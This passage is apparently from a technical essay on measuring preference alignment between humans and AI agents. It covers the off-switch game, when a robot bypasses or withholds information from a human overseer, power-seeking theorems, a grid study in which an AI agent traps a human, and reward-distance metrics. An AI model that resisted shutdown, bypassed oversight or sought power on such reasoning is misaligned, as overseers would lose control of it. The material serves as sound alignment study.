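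The human and the robot may still fail to coordinate. An optimal pair of policies is the best they can do if they agree on a plan before the human learns θ. But several pairs may be optimal, and a human who follows one can mislead a robot that follows another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem to later work.

They also assume that the robot's payoff is the human's reward. They contrast the robot with an employee, who has his own desires, and argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the designer's inability to specify the right reward function. That is true by construction of the robot in a CIRL game, but it doesn't follow for a machine whose designers have trained it on a proxy for the human's reward.

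### The off-switch game

A robot with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that shares the human's payoff would have this reason too. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human and the robot both receive U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

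A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the expected value given the robot's beliefs. Without the human's decision, the robot would act if E[U] were positive and otherwise switch itself off, so its best alternative is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

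Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, a gain of 4, because the human prevents the action whenever it would do harm.

If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot free information about whether U is positive, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The robot has no reason to resist being switched off, because the human does this only when it serves their shared goal.

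The gain from deferring vanishes if the robot is certain whether U is positive or negative, and is small if the robot is nearly certain. With a 0.99 probability of +10 and a 0.01 probability of −10, acting has an expected value of 9.8 and deferring 9.9, a gain of 0.1. Any loss of utility from asking reduces this gain. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, report that earlier work by Freedman and Gleave found free human feedback to be necessary for the main results.

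Human mistakes also reduce the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. When U is either +10 or −10, this human blocks good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate, e. In the original example, deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. Since acting is worth 2, the robot should bypass a human who is wrong more than 40% of the time. The robot that is 99% sure should bypass a human who is wrong more than 1% of the time. The researchers note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

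If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. If π′ were zero everywhere, the human's use of the off switch would carry no information about U, and the robot would never gain by leaving the switch working.

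Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because a robot that knows too little about what the human wants can't choose useful actions to propose. In simulations, the human did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified, and extra uncertainty hurt the human more when more actions were available. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

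*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's side of the exchange more carefully than earlier work, treating the human's response as a message to the robot. It finds that the human has no incentive to lie, because with identical preferences a false message would only lead the robot to do something both liked less.

### Robots with private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the common payoff and the rational human. In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on the human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code was written for either 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely. Only the human knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code.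 Not running the code gives them both 0, and running it gives them both the following payoffs.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. A human with version 1.0 would get an average payoff of −1 by allowing the code, so she refuses. With version 2.0, the average is 2, so she allows it. The pair's expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

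They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most they can achieve without talking. If they could pool what they know, they would run only the code that worked, and their expected payoff would be 2. In this game, the assistant bypasses the human because doing so raises her expected payoff. An observer who saw only that the assistant had ignored its off switch might wrongly conclude that its preferences differed from hers.

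Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human observes everything it observes. If the assistant observes everything the human observes, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the game with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the optimal assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, it waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra information allows a better division of decisions, which in this case involves less waiting. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the human a few more messages, can also reduce how often it defers.

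More information never lowers the best expected payoff the pair can achieve. This guarantee depends on the human understanding the assistant's policy. In the file example, she can infer from the assistant's decision to ask that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who overlooks such clues and decides only from what she sees herself. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant that could choose what to show her might have reason to show her less, even though their preferences are identical.

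## When preferences are disjoint

Disjoint preferences are either opposed, like those of chess players, or about different features of the world, like those of the flatmates who care about temperature and music. Opposed preferences guarantee conflict, but whether preferences about different things lead to conflict depends on what the two agents must share.

### Constant-sum games

The utilities of H and Opposite add up to 3 at every outcome, so any choice between outcomes is a constant-sum game for them. If a change of outcome raises H's utility by 1, it lowers Opposite's by 1, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on another. The same is true of gambles, because the two expected utilities also add up to 3.

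A constant-sum game is zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to 0. As *zero sum is a misnomer* points out, rescaling the payoffs can change their total, but the outcomes still lie on a downward-sloping straight line, as on Schelling's graph.

Pure conflict is easier to analyse than most games. Suppose Holmes and Moriarty each choose between two stations. Moriarty wins if they choose the same one, and Holmes wins otherwise. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If either player chooses by flipping a coin, he wins half the time whatever the other does. Each can therefore guarantee himself an expected payoff of 1/2, so neither can expect more against a competent opponent.

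In every two-player constant-sum game, all Nash equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and an equilibrium strategy secures the most that a player can guarantee. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) shows that both properties can fail in a version with more players. These properties can also fail for two players with identical preferences, as in the earlier coordination game, where one equilibrium was worth 10 to each player and another was worth 5. Two players with opposed preferences can't end up at an outcome that is worse for both than another. A phone call like the one that would help the two sales agents is no use to them, because no message could make both of them better off.

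### Strictly competitive games

The game theorist Robert Aumann called a two-player game strictly competitive if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other has the reverse preference. His outcomes include the gambles that result when players randomise. He claimed that a game is strictly competitive if and only if utility scales can be chosen so that the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell of the payoff table.

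Textbooks repeated this claim without proof, while other writers treated strictly competitive games as a broader class than zero-sum games. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that Aumann was right. Let R be the table of Row's gains and L the table of Column's losses. Suppose that whenever the players change their strategies, randomised or not, Row's expected gain and Column's expected loss both rise, both fall or both stay the same. Then, in every cell,

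L = λR + μ, where λ is positive.

Rescaling Column's utilities therefore makes the game zero-sum.

The result would be easy to prove if we knew that the players disagreed about every possible gamble over the cells. But players who randomise independently can produce only some of these gambles. In a table with two rows and two columns, for example, they can't split the probability between the top-left and bottom-right cells alone, because both players would have to use each of their strategies some of the time, and the other two cells would then come up as well.

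One of the two proofs Adler and colleagues give works as follows:

1. The cell where Row gains most must also be the cell where Column loses most. Otherwise, some change of cell would increase Column's loss without increasing Row's gain. The same reasoning applies to the cell where Row gains least.
2. Rescale both tables so that they run from 0 to 1. Suppose they still differ somewhere, and let c be the cell where they differ most.
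3. By mixing the strategies that lead to Row's best and worst cells, the players can give Row any expected gain from 0 to 1. They can therefore match Row's gain in c exactly. Row is then indifferent between this mixture and c, so Column must be too.
4. The average difference between the tables over the mixture must therefore equal the difference in c. But the mixture sometimes produces Row's best cell, where the tables agree, and no cell has a larger difference than c. The average must be smaller, which is a contradiction, so the rescaled tables are identical.

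*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) calls the original claim a folk theorem, meaning a result that specialists accepted before anyone had proved it, and gives two proofs of a more general version.

### Opposed rankings without total conflict

Some authors define strict competition using only choices made without randomising. This definition admits more games, as Adler and colleagues note, including some in which the players have something to agree about.

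Suppose a couple must choose whether to live in her home town, a city halfway between, or his home town. Her utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0, and his are 0, 0.8 and 1. They disagree about every pair of places, so Kendall's τ between their rankings is −1. But a coin flip between the two home towns gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the city. Both would rather settle on the city than flip a coin, as Schelling's players with opposed rankings would rather settle on the middle outcome.

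They would also both prefer the city to a biased coin flip, as long as the chance of her town is between 20% and 80%, because each prefers the city to any gamble that gives their own town less than an 80% chance. If the city were worth only 0.3 to each, both would prefer a fair coin flip to the city. They would disagree about every gamble only if the city's utilities for the two of them added up to exactly 1, for example 0.7 for her and 0.3 for him.

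### Payoffs that never vary

If every cell of a game table contains the payoffs 1, 1, the players' payoffs are always equal, so the game is a common-payoff game. The payoffs also always add up to 2, so it is a constant-sum game. The players' preferences are both identical and opposed, because both players are indifferent between all outcomes and reversing complete indifference leaves it unchanged.

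No measure can meet Sourbut and colleagues' requirement in this case, because it would have to rate the players as both perfectly aligned and perfectly misaligned. One could call them aligned, since neither can do anything the other would mind, or leave the measure undefined, since there are no preferences to compare. Formulas that divide by the spread of an agent's utilities are already undefined here, because they give 0/0.

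Such a table can also describe players who care a great deal about the outcome but can't affect it. Two fans of rival football teams watching a match on television can't change the score, so every cell contains the same gamble over results. Their preferences about the match are opposed, but their choices don't bring them into conflict.

### Preferences about different things

Now suppose that H cares only about heat and another agent, A, cares only about light. H's utility is the number of units of heat, and A's is the number of units of light. If heat and light can each be set anywhere from 0 to 10 without affecting the other, both agents get 10, so they have no reason to quarrel and don't need to communicate.

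If the heater and the lamp share a battery that holds 10 units, heat + light = 10 once the battery is empty. Every unit H gains is a unit A loses. The agents are now in a constant-sum game, although neither cares what the other wants.

Suppose instead that there is no battery, and each agent owns 5 logs and 5 candles. Each log gives one unit of heat and each candle one unit of light. If they keep what they have, each gets 5 units of what it wants. If H swaps its candles for A's logs, each gets 10, the most available, even though they share no goal.

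Ownership matters here even though each agent owns things it doesn't value. If H seized A's logs, A would still have 5 units of light and would seem no worse off, but it would have nothing left to offer for H's candles. If H owned everything from the start, A might get 10 units of light or none, because H cares only about heat and would have no reason to help or harm A.

When two agents' preferences are disjoint, a measure that compares their rankings changes with the outcomes we include. Suppose one agent cares only about heat and the other only about light, and each can be on or off. The agents agree that both on is better than both off, and disagree about heat alone and light alone. In each of the other four pairs of outcomes, one agent is indifferent. With one agreement and one disagreement, Kendall's τ_b is 0. If the battery must run exactly one device at a time, only the disagreement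 remains and τ_b is −1. If one switch controls both devices, only the agreement remains and τ_b is 1. The utility functions are the same in all three cases, so the functions alone can't determine whether the agents are in conflict.

### Instrumental convergence

The battery shows how agents that want different things can compete for the means of getting them. Something has instrumental value to an agent if it helps bring about something else the agent values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values, such as survival and resources, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. This claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

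It matters for alignment because it suggests that unrelated goals often lead to conflict. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. The machine might convert the planet, and everyone on it, into computing equipment. It would compete with people for the matter and energy they need to live, even though its goal didn't involve harming them.

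Instrumental convergence implies conflict only if the agents want a means that they can't both use, and taking it suits at least one of them better than sharing or trading. Some useful means don't meet these conditions. H and A both benefit if someone repairs the wiring of their house, so they have a reason to cooperate on it even if their goals are unrelated. An agent on a distant planet could collect all the resources there without making people on Earth worse off.

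### Formal work on power-seeking

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether machines would tend to seek power, a worry some researchers have dismissed as people projecting human instincts onto software. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states, collects a reward in each, and chooses actions that affect which state comes next. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, with a reward t steps away counting for γ^t of its full value.

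They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V\*_R(s, γ) be the highest total reward an agent could expect from state s if its reward function were R. Averaging over the reward functions it might have gives

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

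Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward there, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so that is its POWER. In general, an agent that can reach any of n states in one step, including its present state, and stay there has a POWER of n/(n + 1). If an agent could stay in only one of two states and had to leave the other after each visit, its POWER would be lower than 2/3 and would approach 7/12 as it became more patient.

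These numbers depend on which goals we consider likely. If we were certain that the agent's only reward came from being switched off, the switched-off state would have the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of reassigning the same rewards among the states.

The video game Pac-Man illustrates this counting. Suppose Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is best in two of them. In the other four, a piece of fruit is best, so Pac-Man has a reason to stay alive even though no assignment rewards survival itself.

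Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an agent's options in one state include a copy of its options in another, once we relabel some of the states. Then at least as many reassignments give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. A similar result holds for actions, so keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions in many environments. Being switched off leaves an agent with only one option, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions in such environments.

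Real agents rarely act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not require optimality. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that favours death has n counterparts of its own that favour survival, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as death. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 for an agent that maximises utility. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

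Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. They also warn that a trained agent may not pursue the reward its designers used, because rewards change the agent during training without necessarily making it try to maximise them.

### Two agents on a grid

These results compare the options of a single agent and don't show that two agents would compete. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents that move around a grid. One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents a powerful AI. The procedure had four steps:

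1. Draw a reward function for each agent, with a random reward from 0 to 1 for every combination of positions the two agents could occupy.
2. Train H to act optimally while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and train A to act optimally against it. This represents an AI that learns so fast that the human seems to stand still.
4. Repeat with many pairs of reward functions, and average the future reward each agent gets from every combination of positions. After the same adjustments as in the single-agent formula, this average is the agent's POWER.

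The researchers then compared two correlations. The correlation between the agents' rewards measures how similar their final goals are. The correlation between their POWERs, across all combinations of positions, measures whether situations useful to one agent are also useful to the other.

On a 3×3 grid, agents with identical rewards had identical POWERs. H had more POWER when A was in the centre, where A had the most options. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because A could respond to H's behaviour but H could not respond to A's. When the agents' rewards were independent (correlation 0), the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, and H had more POWER when A was in a corner.

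Harris and his co-author call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. To find out how similar the agents' goals had to be for it to disappear, they gave the agents identical rewards in some trials and independent rewards in the rest. The correlation between POWERs reached 0 when the correlation between rewards was about 0.2. Other ways of correlating the rewards could give a different figure.

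The experiments on a maze of 31 cells used only independent rewards. Harris and simonsdsuo varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell. The correlations between POWERs were as follows:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (γ = 0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| **Far-sighted (γ = 0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations were negative, but the rule against sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood next to each other, so they had a shared interest in staying apart. When A was far-sighted, it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. A's POWER was highest when H was in the corridor and A was close enough to block the exit. Signs of this tactic appeared quite suddenly once γ rose above about 0.9.

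The agents' goals are "independent" in a narrower sense than the flatmates' goals. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so each cares where the other stands. They rank the same outcomes in unrelated ways, like H and Unrelated in the earlier example. If each agent cared only about its own position and they could share cells, neither could affect the other's POWER, and the correlation between their POWERs would be exactly 0. In the experiments, however, the more control one agent has over the combination of positions, the less the other has, as with the charge in the battery.

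The negative correlations may also be partly due to the training procedure. H learned its policy alongside an agent that moved at random, and H couldn't adapt once A began to exploit it. In early tests, the results changed considerably when A followed a different policy during H's training. The researchers say their conclusions are based on examples, not a systematic study. They also warn against using the reward correlation to measure alignment in real applications. Two reward functions can be highly correlated overall even if A's best outcomes are among H's worst, and a capable A would pursue those outcomes.

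### Do the theorems predict what AI systems will do?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems give little support to the prediction that AI systems will take power from humanity. One reason is that the theorems mostly concern shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at others' expense. Their definition of power also applies to any goal, so an agent that seeks a better position to help people or save whales is seeking power in this sense, but it need not threaten anyone.

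Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people may not help an agent keep its options open, because a world without people to interact with could offer it fewer options. Gallow shows more generally that agents have few convergent goals unless we make substantial assumptions about what they want.

In one objection, Thorstad models shutdown as a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, instead of a single switched-off state. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and in each state it does something like counting sheep. With 100 such states and random rewards, entering Dreamland would give the agent a POWER of about 0.99, compared with 2/3 for the agent that could choose between two states. The theorems would then imply that most reward functions favour Dreamland over a small set of options in the outside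 world.

If the theorems predict behaviour, people could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. It is more plausible that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The same must hold for shutdown, because a modeller could represent it as one state or as a hundred. This undermines any prediction that rests only on counting states.

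Defenders of instrumental convergence could argue instead that an agent with work to do in the outside world can't do it from Dreamland or while switched off, which is a good reason for it to avoid both. But this assumes that the agent has goals in the outside world, and the theorems were meant to apply to almost any goal.

The theorems also don't show how likely each reassignment of rewards is. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would increase the number of reassignments that favour a crime without making the person more dangerous. Training likewise doesn't choose an AI system's goals by random shuffling.

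Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale, and they left extending the theory to trained agents for later work. Thorstad's objection is more or less reassuring depending on the goals that training produces. He acknowledges that training sometimes goes wrong. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to shrink as systems learn from broader data, and notes that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. However, a language model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do given the opportunity.

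Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent whose preferences were disjoint from ours would not have these concerns. Thorstad holds back because of preferences he shares with the bank's customers, so his example is reassuring about an AI system only to the extent that its preferences overlap with people's.

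## Measuring overlap from utility functions

The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so most measures built on utility functions first convert each function to a standard form that is the same for all functions describing the same preferences. They then calculate the distance between the two standard forms. Sourbut and colleagues' measure for delegation games works this way, as do the distances that reinforcement learning researchers use to compare reward functions.

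### Correlation over outcomes

The most familiar standard form has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To reach it, we give each outcome a probability, subtract the agent's mean utility from each of its utilities, and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. The Pearson correlation between H and an assistant A is the average product of their standardised utilities:

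ρ = E[(U_H − μ_H)(U_A − μ_A)] / (σ_H σ_A).

Here μ is the mean of an agent's utilities and σ is their standard deviation. An outcome raises the correlation if both agents consider it better than their average or both consider it worse, and lowers it if one considers it better and the other worse. If the four outcomes w, x, y and z are equally likely, H's utilities for them differ from their mean by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and Near's by 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The products of these differences average 1 and each agent's variance (σ²) is 1.25, so the correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

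| | Kendall's τ | Correlation ρ | Distance √((1 − ρ)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Near** | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| **Top-only** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| **Unrelated** | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| **Opposite** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Unlike τ, correlation separates Top-only from Unrelated, because it takes into account the size of utility differences as well as their order. Top-only agrees with H about the largest difference, between w and z. If H's utility for w were 1,000, as in the earlier example, Near's correlation with H would fall to 0.26 and Top-only's would rise to 0.77.

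The distance in the last column has a geometric meaning. Take an agent's four utilities, subtract their mean, and treat the results as the coordinates of an arrow in four-dimensional space. Then rescale the arrow to length 1. If h and a are the arrows for H and A, their dot product is ρ, and the squared distance between their tips is

|h − a|² = |h|² + |a|² − 2(h · a) = 2 − 2ρ.

Half the distance between the tips is therefore √((1 − ρ)/2). Halving the distance makes its largest possible value 1, which occurs when the arrows point in opposite directions. The arrows of uncorrelated agents are at right angles and have a halved distance of 0.71, so a value of 0.5 does not mean that two agents are halfway to being unrelated.

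Other standard forms give different scores. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that sets the utility of one chosen outcome, rather than the mean utility, to 0. If we choose z and compare the directions of the resulting arrows, Near's score rises from 0.8 to 0.93 and Unrelated's falls from 0 to −0.33. Copy still scores 1 and Opposite still scores −1, because the preferences alone fix the ends of the scale. The scores in between depend partly on which standard form we use.

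### The weighting of outcomes

The scores also depend on the probability we assign to each outcome. Near differs from H only about w and x. If only those two can occur, its correlation with H is −1, the same as Opposite's. If w and x each have a 45% chance and y and z each have 5%, the correlation is 0.26. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how we list the outcomes. Listing z as two outcomes that differ only in a detail neither agent cares about raises Near's score from 0.8 to 0.85. Copy scores 1 and Opposite −1 under any weighting that leaves at least two outcomes possible.

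*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) defines alignment between a person and whoever controls a decision as the correlation between their objectives under a declared probability measure over the relevant states. The measure determines how much weight each state gets, so a score is incomplete without it. Farzulla warns that an experiment may label two agents "opposed" even though their objectives aren't negatively correlated over the states they can reach. He also reports that changing the range of targets in his own experiments changed the conclusions about opposition.

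He also separates alignment from authorisation, because a controller can share the objectives of people who never agreed to its control. His evidence does not show that correlation predicts how well agents will get along. He combined alignment, stakes and missing information into one formula for friction between agents. In simulations using narrow stand-ins for these quantities, the formula predicted reward losses less well than a model that gave each quantity an independent effect.

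Like τ_b, correlation is undefined for an assistant that is indifferent between all outcomes. Farzulla excludes constant objectives from the definition and leaves them to a distance-based measure. Skalse and colleagues leave a constant function at the origin, where the arrows start. Its distance from every other agent is then 0.5 on the scale in the table, so an indifferent assistant would be closer to H than Unrelated is. They also allow a version that measures the angle between arrows and assigns 90 degrees when one function is constant, which would put the indifferent assistant as far from H as Unrelated is.

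### Reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each step from one state to the next. Comparing two reward functions step by step can be misleading, because very different rewards can express the same preferences about behaviour.

Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can reach a kitchen through a corridor. The human's reward function gives 10 for stepping from the corridor into the kitchen, where the task ends. Another reward function gives 6 for stepping from the hall into the corridor, −6 for stepping back, and 4 for stepping into the kitchen. Without discounting, every route from the hall to the kitchen earns 10 under both, however often the robot turns back. Yet the correlation between the two functions over the three possible steps is only 0.36.

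Designers add such rewards to give an agent feedback before it reaches its goal. The −6 is essential. Without it, the robot could earn as much as it liked by walking back and forth between the hall and the corridor. Potential shaping is the general form of this technique. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward R for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′ to

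R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, γ is 1 and the potential is 6 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Over a run of T steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel, and the total changes by γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). When γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing as the run goes on. The second depends only on where the agent starts, which it can't affect, so the optimal policies stay the same. Any other kind of addition would change them for some reward function and environment.

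### EPIC

Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching what it does. This is slow, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, add that a good result can also be misleading, because an agent like Top-only behaves perfectly until its favourite outcome becomes unreachable. They therefore propose Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two reward functions directly.

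EPIC first removes any shaping by converting each reward function to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, b, t′) − R(s, b, t′) − γR(t, b, t′)],

where b is a random action, and t and t′ are random states drawn independently. The three terms in brackets are the discounted average reward for a random step out of s′, the average for a random step out of s, and the discounted average for a random step from anywhere. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average reward for a random step out of s. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

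The second step applies the correlation distance from the table above to the two converted functions. A "coverage distribution" sets how much each possible transition counts. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward function. If a robot follows an optimal policy for R_A instead of one for the human's reward function R_H, then

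human's regret ≤ 16K ‖R_H‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_H‖ is the overall size of the human's rewards. K is large if either policy often takes steps to which the coverage distribution gives little weight. The bound holds even in environments that nobody has tested, but it is loose. With γ at 0.99, the factor multiplying the distance is 1,600 before we count K and the size of the rewards. Its main message is that regret approaches 0 as the distance does.

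No lower bound of this kind could hold in every environment. If the agent moves to a random state whatever it does, all policies have the same expected return, so regret is 0 however much the reward functions differ.

The distance also distinguishes reward functions that look the same in a single test of behaviour. In a small grid world, two reward functions with the same optimal policy were 0.27 apart. On a slippery grid, only one of them would make a robot take a longer route to avoid falling off a cliff.

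In a larger experiment, a simulated object had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by four methods, measured how far each was from the true reward, and trained policies on each. They scored the policies by the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a reward function called Mirage to defeat the measure. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

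| Reward function | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| **Learned from reward labels** | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| **Learned from preferences** | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| **Inverse RL, states only** | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| **Inverse RL, states and actions** | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| **Mirage** | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

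Among the learned functions, a small distance was associated with good performance in both mazes. Mirage had a smaller distance than any of them but performed about as badly as the worst. The distances in the table weight steps by how often a randomly moving agent takes them, and such an agent rarely finds the mirage. When Gleave and colleagues mixed random and expert behaviour, Mirage's distance rose to 0.40. Near has the same weighting problem, but an agent that maximises Mirage's reward will seek out the states that got little weight.

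EPIC also counts steps that can't happen. To convert the rewards in the kitchen example, it would need a reward for jumping straight from the hall to the kitchen. A learned reward function may give inaccurate values for steps unlike those in its training data, so *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a variant, DARD, that uses knowledge of how the environment works to focus on steps that are closer to being possible.

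### STARC metrics

Skalse and colleagues asked what a correct distance between reward functions must guarantee. They begin with a second way reward functions can differ without affecting behaviour. If an action is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the agent can't influence which happens, a reward of 10 for every attempt has the same expected value as a reward of 20 for success and nothing for failure. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of this kind of redistribution, shaping and positive rescaling. EPIC removes differences in shaping and scale but not in redistribution.

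Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove all three. One way to convert the rewards is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and use

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is the state that actually follows, and V(s) is the expected total reward from s under π. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Dividing by a measure of the function's size removes the scale. The metric is the distance between the two normalized results.

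Skalse and colleagues prove two guarantees for all STARC metrics. Let J_H(π) be the human's expected total reward from policy π. A metric d is sound if, for some constant u, whenever R_A ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J_H(π₁) − J_H(π₂) ≤ u × (max J_H − min J_H) × d(R_H, R_A).

The left side is what the human loses when a robot moves from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket on the right is the difference between the best and worst results the human could get. A metric is complete if the human's loss from some such move is at least a constant l times the same product. A small distance is then both sufficient and necessary to keep the worst loss small.

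For a single choice among gambles, we can calculate H's worst loss exactly. Near gives w a utility of 2, so it would accept a 2/3 chance of x and a 1/3 chance of z in place of w. H's utility would fall from 3 to 4/3, a loss of 56% of the difference between H's best and worst outcomes. This is the most H can lose from any exchange that Near would accept.

| | Distance from H | Largest loss to H, as a share of H's range |
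|---|---|---|
| **Copy** | 0 | 0% |
| **Near** | 0.32 | 56% |
| **Top-only** | 0.63 | 89% |
| **Unrelated** | 0.71 | 100% |
| **Opposite** | 1 | 100% |

The loss is between 1 and 1.8 times the distance for every assistant except Copy. Top-only caused H no loss in the earlier table when w was available, because each assistant chose its favourite option. The guarantee for STARC metrics also covers an assistant that only partly maximises its own utility.

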